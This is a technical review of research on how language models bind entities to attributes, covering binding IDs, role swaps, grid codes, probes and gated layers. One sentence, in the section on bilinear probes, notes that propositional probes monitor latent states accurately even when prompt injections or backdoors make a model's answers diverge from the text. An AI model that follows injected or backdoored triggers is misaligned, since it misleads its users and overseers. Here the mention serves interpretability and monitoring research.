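Researchers have run related interventions on names and their attributes in language models. Even if a constant vector worked, the model could still be binding. If Ann and Bob each have their own token position, an additive code at each position is enough to distinguish the owner from the tenant.

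## What joins entities to their attributes in trained language models?

In most tests so far, language models join an entity to its attribute by adding matching tags to the vectors at their two token positions. To answer a question about the pair, the model uses attention to compare the tags, so it doesn't need to multiply the entity's vector by the attribute's. The evidence is strongest for short, artificial texts, and some results suggest that models also use other codes alongside the tags.

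### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, named these tags binding IDs. In their main task, a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and has to say which city Bob lives in. If the code is additive, the vectors at the four important tokens are

alice + s₁, france + t₁, bob + s₂, thailand + t₂,

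where s₁ and t₁ are the tags of the first pair, and s₂ and t₂ those of the second. Feng and Steinhardt estimated t₂ − t₁ by averaging over 500 samples, so that the individual countries cancelled out. They then added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand".

Exchanging the countries' tags made LLaMA-30B answer as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the tags of Alice and Bob instead had the same effect. Exchanging both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the tags matched again. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

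The tags are not simply token positions. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions that rotary embedding assigns to the two entities, the answers stayed the same. The tags also transfer between tasks. With three people in the text, tags estimated from descriptions of coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 31% for random vectors.

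Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs. LLaMA has gated MLPs and Pythia has plain ones, so binding IDs do not depend on gates. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies a similar test to models trained from scratch, estimating the tags from half of the entities and testing them on the other half.

### Exchanging two people's roles

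*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested the additive account much more broadly. It covered 11 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons, company hierarchies and gene networks. Each prompt stated two relations among three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Each condition had 50 trials, with new names drawn for each trial.

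In one experiment, the prompt made Alice the mother of Beth and Beth the mother of Carol. The vectors at the first "Beth" were replaced with those at the first "Eve" in "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." The model then gave Alice as Eve's mother, whereas it should have given Daisy if the token "Eve" stored the fact that Daisy is her mother. It also gave Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second sentence of the edited prompt still contained "Beth". Eve had evidently taken over Beth's role in the family, which suggests that the transplanted vectors held Eve's name together with a role that was the same in both prompts.

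The next experiment tested whether name and role combine by addition. Qin and colleagues placed one name, say Daisy, first in one prompt and last in another, and subtracted the first set of vectors from the second. Under an additive code, the name cancels and leaves a role-swap vector, last − first. They added it to Alice and subtracted it from Carol in a prompt with different names:

(alice + first) + (last − first) = alice + last
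(carol + last) − (last − first) = carol + first

The model then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places in the family. The same happened in most settings and in most models that could do the task. This test is stricter than Feng and Steinhardt's because a vector estimated from a single name still contains whatever is specific to that name.

### From name to role and back

Qin and colleagues then asked where the model looks up names and roles. Attention reads earlier tokens only through their keys and values. To remove a name from a key or value, they replaced the vector with its average over prompts with other names.

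The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but they failed with the reverse arrangement. This fits a two-stage search. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model first finds Beth by name and copies her role. It then works out her mother's role, finds the token with that role and copies the name Alice.

Very few keys and values have to contain names. In Gemma-3-27B, Qin and colleagues removed names from all but about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, before performance clearly began to decline. These 200 are sufficient but not necessary, because at some stages of the pruning the discarded keys and values could also support correct answers on their own.

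Editing this small set changed the model's recall in one direction only. Qin and colleagues replaced the selected values at "Alice" with the corresponding values at "Daisy" from another prompt. The model then answered "Daisy" when asked for Beth's mother, but still answered "Beth" when asked for Alice's daughter. To answer the first question, the model copies a name from the edited values. To answer the second, it uses Alice's name only in the keys, which the researchers did not edit.

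Multiplying a product such as alice ⊙ beth by either name returns the other, so the same product could be used to answer both questions. The false memory worked in only one direction, which suggests that the model doesn't answer from a single bound vector. The residual stream could still contain such a vector, because the edit changed the values computed from the stream and not the stream itself.

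On yes-or-no questions, editing the keys changed answers from yes to no and from no to yes. To decide whether Alice is Beth's mother, the model only has to look up both roles and compare them, so it doesn't need to turn a role back into a name.

### How addition can be enough

Two lookups of this kind can do the work of a tensor product. Suppose that pair i consists of an entity eᵢ with tag sᵢ at one position and an attribute fᵢ with tag tᵢ at another. A first head matches the entity q in the question against the stored entities and copies their tags. Without softmax, it returns Σᵢ (q·eᵢ)sᵢ. A second head compares this result with the attributes' tags through a learned matrix W and copies the attributes:

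Σᵢⱼ (q·eᵢ)(sᵢᵀWtⱼ)fⱼ.

If sᵢᵀWtⱼ is one for tags of the same pair and zero otherwise, this simplifies to

Σᵢ (q·eᵢ)fᵢ = (Σᵢ fᵢeᵢᵀ)q.

The matrix in brackets is a sum of tensor products, one for each entity and its attribute. The two heads therefore return exactly what a tensor-product memory would, although no component computes fᵢeᵢᵀ. All the multiplication happens while the heads read, first in the matching scores and then when the attention weights multiply the values. Softmax reduces the contribution of imperfect matches.

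Writing the tags requires no multiplication of activations beyond attention. A head at "France" can attend to "Alice" and copy her tag, and the head's output-value map can turn s₁ into t₁. This requires no hidden neurons, but the two lookups must happen in successive layers.

The scheme works only if each position holds one entity, because two names and two tags add up to the same sum whichever tag belongs to which name. Token positions therefore replace the bound vectors of a VSA.

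Two findings are evidence of this reliance on positions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-70B reads texts about objects in boxes, it does not encode the state of all the boxes in the residual stream at the final token. Most of the models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested also did poorly when a sentence attached two facts to the word "food", a case where an additive code should fail.

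### A grid of entities and relations

If an entity has several attributes, one tag per entity is not enough to tell them apart. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that state several facts about each entity. For example, one text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Berlin belongs to the second entity, Jose, and the second relation, place of residence. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), the same team had identified a subspace for the order of entities and attributes.

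In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Dai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the vector at each attribute to its entity number and relation number. A subspace of two to five dimensions was enough for a nearly perfect fit. In a two-dimensional plot, the attributes formed a grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other. If u and v are these two directions, Berlin's tag is itself a sum, roughly 2u + 2v.

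The plot alone is weak evidence for a sum. Suppose the model gave every combination of entity and relation its own random vector, and these vectors were orthogonal. If we weight each vector by its entity number and add them up, the dot product of any vector with this total is proportional to that vector's entity number. The same works for relations. A fitted map could therefore produce a perfect grid even if the model doesn't contain one.

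The interventions by Dai and colleagues are more informative. They moved the vector at an attribute such as "Berlin" to points across the plane and asked a question for which that attribute was the right answer. The attribute's score was highest when the vector lay in its own cell of the grid and fell smoothly with distance from the centre. With random vectors, moving along the entity direction would raise or lower the score steadily, without a peak at a middle entity. Disturbing the vectors within the plane also lowered accuracy sharply, but disturbing them in a random plane had little effect.

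Their questions took the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so the model had to get the relation from the example and the entity from "Jose". When they shifted the relation number at the example's attribute by one, the score of the original answer fell and the score of Jose's next attribute rose. They propose that the model combines the two numbers at the last token and then retrieves the attribute from the matching cell. A sum is enough for this lookup because softmax turns the sum of two match scores into a product.

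The relation numbers depend on more than order, since attributes with similar relations, such as a job someone hates and a job they dislike, had similar coordinates. The grid's position also differed by topic. A map fitted to one topic worked poorly on some others until Dai and colleagues shifted the new vectors. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, which brings the averages of matching cells together however the model encodes them. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether topics share a grid.

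### Where order becomes unreliable

Longer lists show the limits of tags based on order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, two of them on ten binding tasks and the other seven on two tasks. Their lists contained up to 20 groups of entities. To distinguish three ways of retrieving an answer, they transplanted the vector at the last token of one prompt into another.

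Take the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The transplanted vector comes from a prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The answer then depends on what the vector contains:

| Mechanism | Content of the transplanted vector | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
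| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The group that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

"Positional" here means based on a group's place in the list, which is similar to a binding ID or Dai and colleagues' entity number. In Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for the first and last groups. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the answers that no single mechanism predicted came from nearby groups.

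The geometry of the tags may explain this pattern. Suppose that the tag of group i is i times a fixed direction. A query's dot product with the tags then rises or falls steadily along the list, so it can single out only the first or last group. To favour group g in the middle, the keys need a second coordinate. With the key (i, i²) and the query (2g, −1), the score is

2gi − i² = g² − (i − g)².

This is highest at g, but only one unit lower for the neighboring groups. A VSA avoids the problem by giving its roles random vectors, which are all about equally far apart.

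Models compensate with the other two mechanisms. The lexical one resembles an induction head. The token "tea" carries a transformed copy of "Tim", so when asked about Tim, the model can use his name to find "tea". This can't work for "Who loves tea?", because the model has not yet read "tea" when it processes "Tim". It first has to obtain a pointer to "Tim" and then use it to retrieve the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer or the answer itself by transplanting a vector from one prompt into another that did not contain the first prompt's answer, such as "cod". The model did not output "cod", but it did when they transplanted the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer.

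Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the model's probabilities with a formula that adds a bell curve around the positional group to a spike at each of the other two groups. The predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical distributions. Using position alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from assuming all groups are equally likely.

These results are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues, who found no sign that Eve's token carried her mother's name. Their prompts named only three entities, and order is usually enough in such short lists. Both kinds of information can deteriorate in long texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became very diffuse for the first half of the groups, except the very first.

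### What the additive tests could miss

The role-swap test gave unexpected results on some tasks in the ordering family, which includes comparisons of age, height and direction. Qin and colleagues suspect that previous-token heads had copied the original roles to the tokens after each name, which the swap didn't change. A term that depends on both name and role could also make the swap fail, and the answers alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

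An interaction term could still exist where the swap succeeded. Suppose changing the role shifts the vector for name n by δ + εₙ, where δ is the same for every name and εₙ is specific to n, perpendicular to δ and equally long. The interaction between name and role then accounts for half of the shift's squared length, but a head that reads only the direction of δ responds exactly as it would to an additive code. The tests can also be passed with an incomplete shift, because with two pairs the model only has to decide which tag matches better, and moving little more than half the distance between the tags can reverse its answer. To measure the interaction, researchers would have to split the vectors themselves into role, filler and interaction parts.

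A role is also more complicated than a single tag. In the example with Alice, Beth and Carol, the model has to record that the first role is the mother of the second. Qin and colleagues found that models mostly store each stated relation separately and combine them when a question requires it, with some exceptions in family trees. But a relation between two roles is itself a binding. The swap test moves each role's vector as a whole and doesn't show how the model built that vector.

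*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of a non-additive term. It tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models on sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. A linear probe on the vector at the end of the sentence identified the role correctly in 97.5% to 98.9% of cases. If this vector were just the sum doctor + nurse + agent + patient, it would be the same for both sentences, and the probe could only guess.

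At least one term must therefore depend on both a person and a role. If the model used a matrix M₁ for agents and M₂ for patients, exchanging the two people would change the vector by

(M₁ − M₂)(doctor − nurse).

This change depends on the people, so a probe trained on one pair need not work on another. Probes trained on two pairs of words failed on a third, with 28% accuracy. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this result to the test's set-up because it is well below chance. With only three pairs, it is also weak evidence about the operator.

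If the model used an additive code, one role direction at the entity's own token would work for every name. Probes at that token transferred between word pairs with only 59% to 64% accuracy. However, when the entity comes first in the sentence, the model has usually not yet processed the words that determine its role, so even a perfect additive code would score only about 75%.

Dawlah and colleagues also pushed the vectors along a fitted role direction, which affected binding no more than pushing them along control directions did. This is weak evidence against an additive code because they intervened in only one layer, about three quarters of the way through each model, and the model may already have read the roles by then. A separate check of their editing method also failed in all three models.

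Feng and Steinhardt found a different kind of exception. They gave Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, multiple-choice options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the question. They then copied in just the vectors at the end of the option text from a prompt with the labels swapped. This almost completely changed which label the model assigned to which option. If the model had used binding IDs, the copying should have had no effect, since both prompts had the same options in the same order. The vectors at the end of each option evidently held its label as well. They could still be a sum, option + M label, in which case the model used addition without tags.

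### Bilinear probes

Some methods for reading bindings use a product explicitly. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) translates a model's activations into statements. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", its probes produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that separate probes first identify the individual concepts, and a binding probe then determines which of them belong together.

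The binding probe compares two tokens within a "binding subspace", where the vector of "Greg" is similar to that of "nurse" but not to that of "physicist". If U projects onto this subspace, the similarity of token vectors x and y is (Ux)·(Uy). This has the same form as a query-key score with rank equal to the subspace's dimension, and Feng and Steinhardt had already speculated that attention heads compare binding IDs this way. But the product compares two positions, so the vector at each position can still be the sum of a word and a tag.

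The probes learned from simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They remained accurate under prompt injections, backdoors and gender bias, where the models' own answers did not follow the text. On the gender-bias texts, Dai and colleagues predicted the entity number directly from the vector at the attribute. Their accuracy was 95% for stereotypical pairs and 94% for the opposite ones, both higher than the averages reported for the propositional probes. A linear readout of the tag was therefore enough, without a product of two token vectors.

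Binding has also been studied in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) uses the dot product of two learned projections, like a query and a key, to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the patch tokens with the single summary vector that many of these models compute for the whole image. The full set of patch tokens contained almost all the information about which features belong together, while the summary vector contained less than half. A simple attention probe could extract this information from the patch tokens.

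Several objects have to share one position in the summary vector, so this is where a model would most need a bound vector. Huang and colleagues found that the binding information there was largely quadratic, meaning that a probe has to multiply entries of the vector to extract it. This fits separate slots for different objects better than a tensor product of colour and shape, since a linear probe can detect a red square in a sum of such products. Qwen3-32B has similar slots for the current and previous entity. With separate slots, a probe can linearly read out how red the object in slot k is (aₖ) and how square it is (bₖ), but it has to compute Σₖ aₖbₖ to detect a red square in the image.

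## Do multiplicative components make binding easier to learn?

A component that computes a binding operator efficiently doesn't necessarily change what a model learns in training. A SwiGLU layer needs about half as many neurons as a GELU layer to multiply two vectors, but this doesn't show whether gates also lead a model to learn binding sooner, from less data, or with a different code. Comparing pretrained models can't show this either because they differ in too many other ways, so researchers have to train models with and without gates on the same task.

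### Roles learned from scratch

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models to continue two patterns, ABA and ABB. After "dog cat dog fox owl" the right answer is "fox", and after "dog cat cat fox owl" it is "owl". The tokens changed with every prompt, so the model had to infer each token's role. The standard model used the GPT-2 small architecture, whose MLPs have no gates.

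To test for a general code for the rule, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third token over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages to the third token of a new prompt, in every layer. The share of prompts on which the model then gave the other rule's answer (the flip rate) was 100% for the standard transformer, for a version with separate MLP weights at each position, and for a version that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. When a small MLP replaced the dot product in attention, the flip rate was about 90% and varied more between runs. That version still multiplied values by attention weights.

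A plain MLP, which has no attention, reached 100% in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to solve the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer, but it had less than a fifth as many parameters. It was also helped by its input format, which placed all the token vectors side by side. Its first layer could then compute a sum Σ Wᵢxᵢ with a separate matrix for each position, which is matrix binding.

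The training data mattered much more. The flip rate rose from near 0% with 200 examples to 100% with 100,000 or more. But models trained on few examples also failed on new prompts, so their low flip rates show only that they had not learned the task. A second experiment avoids this problem. When each token appeared only as A or only as B in training, the third token's identity revealed the rule. Models still answered new prompts of this kind almost perfectly, but their flip rate was near zero, compared with 98% when any token could play either role.

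Model size also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer transformer with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when it solved the task. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut that the large one found first.

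They saw similar effects in a binding task, with sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the estimated binding IDs at the final token flipped the answer in 100% of cases for both the transformer and a plain MLP. The rate fell to 44% when tokens had fixed roles in training. With two pairs, though, a tag at the final token may record only which pair to read, so the test is weak evidence of how the MLP stores the pairs.

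### A rotation chosen by the rule

In the ABA and ABB task, the transformer held both query tokens in the stream at the last position, in separate subspaces for A and B. The output depended on only one of these subspaces. Under one rule the right token was already there, and under the other the middle layers appeared to rotate it into place. This resembles matrix binding, except that the context chooses the matrix. If s is 1 for ABA and 0 for ABB, the output subspace ends up with

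owl + s(fox − owl).

This is a product of activations, because s comes from the example and the two words come from the query. But it is an easy product. If v is an entry of fox − owl and always lies between −K and K, two ReLU neurons compute it exactly:

sv = ReLU(v − K(1 − s)) − ReLU(−v − K(1 − s)).

When s is 1, the difference is v, and when s is 0, both neurons output 0. A single SwiGLU neuron can do the same, so a gate saves only one neuron per entry. So the success of models without gates is weak evidence about tasks that require multiplying two arbitrary vectors.

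The evidence for the rotation comes partly from linear probes. Li and Webb trained a probe to identify the answer under one rule and tested it under the other. In the first five layers, the probe's predictions always followed the token's role, which gave the wrong answer under the new rule. From layer 7 on, its predictions were always correct. These tests used the same two query tokens throughout, so they can't distinguish a rotation that works for every token from some other way of swapping those two. Li and Webb also don't establish how the plain MLP solves the task.

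### Gated and plain layers of equal size

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, compared gated and plain MLPs in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They made the gated layers narrower so that both kinds had about the same number of weights. With GELU activations, accuracy averaged 99.4% for gated layers and 66.8% for plain ones. With swish, the averages were 86.0% and 79.7%. Each average covers only five runs, so one failed run can lower it a lot. For example, one of the five gated swish models never learned to generalise, while the other four scored about 99.6%.

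Another remedy besides gates was a layer of four plain MLPs with a router that sent each token to one of them. This layer averaged 99.6%.

Smithline and Mascioli found more suggestive evidence in a further experiment, where they froze the MLP at its random initial weights and trained only the rest of the model. Accuracy averaged 58.5% with a gated layer and 3.9% with a plain one, though it varied enormously between gated runs. A random gated layer already multiplies projections of its input, and in some runs the rest of the model apparently learned to use those products. The gated model did worse than the plain one on another task, adding 7 to three-digit numbers, when training excluded every number whose tens digit was 9. On the excluded numbers, the plain model got 24% of the output digits right and the gated one 2%.

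Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, trained bilinear, SwiGLU and GEGLU networks alongside networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations. One of their targets was

y = x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃,

a sum of two interactions that share the input x₂. Neurons in the bilinear network specialised in one interaction or the other, while most ReLU neurons responded to all three inputs. Removing the neurons for the first interaction left over 90% of the second intact in the bilinear network. In the ReLU network, both deteriorated together.

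Their theory gives a reason. Suppose the target contains a component of strength s, which the layer has so far learned with strength c. With squared error and small initial weights, c changes at the rate

(a² + b²)(s − c),

where a and b measure how strongly the layer's two factors already contain the component. No other component appears in the formula, so each can develop independently. But a and b start small, so learning starts slowly. The derivation also assumes that the learned components already point in the right directions. In the experiment, the target was itself a sum of products, which favours a bilinear network by design.

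A test with three-dimensional rotations is closer to matrix binding with a matrix taken from the input. The networks received an orientation and an angular velocity and predicted the next orientation. Over 200 steps of running on their own predictions, the multiplicative networks kept the orientation vector close to its correct length of one while the others drifted, although a vector of the correct length can still represent the wrong orientation.

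Multiplicative networks also did better on a task that needs no product of activations. The task was to predict the next of 400 positions on a cycle, which a fixed permutation can do. Nema and colleagues turned each network's predicted probabilities into a matrix and applied it repeatedly. The bilinear network's matrix stayed accurate for about 80 steps, and those of the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks for fewer than ten. The bilinear network made more confident predictions at each step, which suggests it simply fitted the data better.

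### Faster fitting

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why gated layers might fit data faster. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix K whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the network's gradients for inputs i and j. When an entry is large, a training step for one input also changes the output for the other. Gradient descent corrects errors quickly along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues and slowly along those with small ones. A large condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, therefore slows training.

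In a wide two-layer network with inputs of length d, adding a gate changes each entry to approximately

Kᵢⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ)/d.

For typical inputs, the extra factor is about one when i = j and smaller otherwise, so the gradients of different inputs interfere less. For example, if the plain network's kernel for two inputs has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3. If the extra factor between those inputs is 0.5, the gate reduces the off-diagonal entries to 0.25, and the eigenvalues become 1.25 and 0.75, a ratio of about 1.7.

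The theory predicts that a plain network learns faster at first and a gated one overtakes it later, and Lyu and colleagues observed this in small networks. They also measured lower condition numbers with gates in GPT-2 and an image model. The gates sped up fitting but did not make the models generalise better. At equal training loss, gated and plain models had about the same gap between training and test loss.

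This account doesn't require the model to bind anything, and neither does Queiruga's argument that gated layers approximate smooth functions with fewer parameters. The kernel theory also describes very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. The two projections in such a network stay nearly random, so the theory can't explain how a layer learns to extract a role with one and a filler with the other.

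At about 500 million parameters, language models with bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs needed almost the same number of batches of web text to reach a given loss. A fully polynomial model, which also replaced softmax with a product of two attention scores, needed about 4% more batches. That figure comes from single runs with settings tuned for softmax, and the polynomial model had about 10% more parameters. At GPT-2 small's size, the polynomial versions did much worse. Both MLP types multiply activations, so comparing them can't show whether multiplication helps. A similar loss also doesn't mean the models bind equally well.

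### Limited memory and limited data

Architecture matters more when a model has to keep many pairs in a fixed-size memory. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares a transformer with Mamba, a recurrent model with such a memory, on recalling targets from 16 cue-target pairs. Mamba needed longer training than the transformer and still made errors.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) varies only how a recurrent model updates its memory. One version rescales each entry separately, while the other also mixes entries through a rank-one matrix, as the delta rule does. With equal numbers of parameters, the rank-one version's recall was 19 percentage points higher with 16 pairs and 32 points higher with 32 pairs. But the simpler version was a weak example of its kind, since a tuned Mamba-2 with the same memory size reached 95.5% with 32 pairs.

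Attention heads with more multiplication may help when training text is scarce. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) added heads that send a comparison of sender and receiver, plus a symbol identifying the sender, instead of the sender's content. After training on 10 million words, their best model chose the grammatical sentence in 70.7% of pairs, compared with 68.2% for the best standard transformer, though the models also differed in activation functions and initialisation. A simpler version that sends only the symbols did equally well at this scale, so the gain did not depend on sending the comparison. With 100 million words, the full version did better on six of seven benchmarks, but this comparison used only one model of each kind.

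### Two objects in one vector

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) trained one transformer to encode a scene of two objects as a single vector and another to encode queries such as "red square". The cosine similarity between the scene and query vectors had to be higher for objects in the scene than for absent ones. Every object in the test scenes combined properties that never appeared together in training.

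No additive code can pass this test, even one with a separate slot for each object. If we add the scores for "red square" and "blue circle" and subtract those for "blue square" and "red circle", the result must be positive for a scene with a red square and a blue circle, in either order, and negative if the colours are exchanged. Under an additive code, adding the scene vectors for the two orders gives the same total before and after the exchange, because each colour and shape appears once in each slot. The results for the two orders would therefore also add up to the same total before and after, which can't be both positive and negative.

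The models learned to pass once their training data covered enough objects. With 400 possible objects, the data had to include about half. With 125,000, increasing the share from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect. Uselis and colleagues then tried to predict the scene vectors from the objects' properties. A formula with elementwise products worked on unseen objects. Across about 500 models, those that generalised best also fitted the formula best.

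The best formula multiplied all four properties in the scene together, whereas a VSA would add one product for each object. Uselis and colleagues compared this formula only with the VSA version and a purely additive one, so other bilinear operators might fit as well. The same formula failed on unseen objects for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Training on a large amount of data is thus not enough to make a model learn a general rule for combining properties if it can do well without one.

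These experiments and those of Li and Webb suggest that the resources a model needs to compute a product depend on its architecture, and that whether it needs a product to generalise depends on the data. The effects of model size and fixed memory show that these two questions are not fully separate, since capacity also affects which solution training finds first. Most of the tasks involve only two objects or pairs, and none involves more than 32. None of these studies compares gated and plain MLPs of equal size on scenes in which many objects share one vector, where being able to compute products with few resources should help most.
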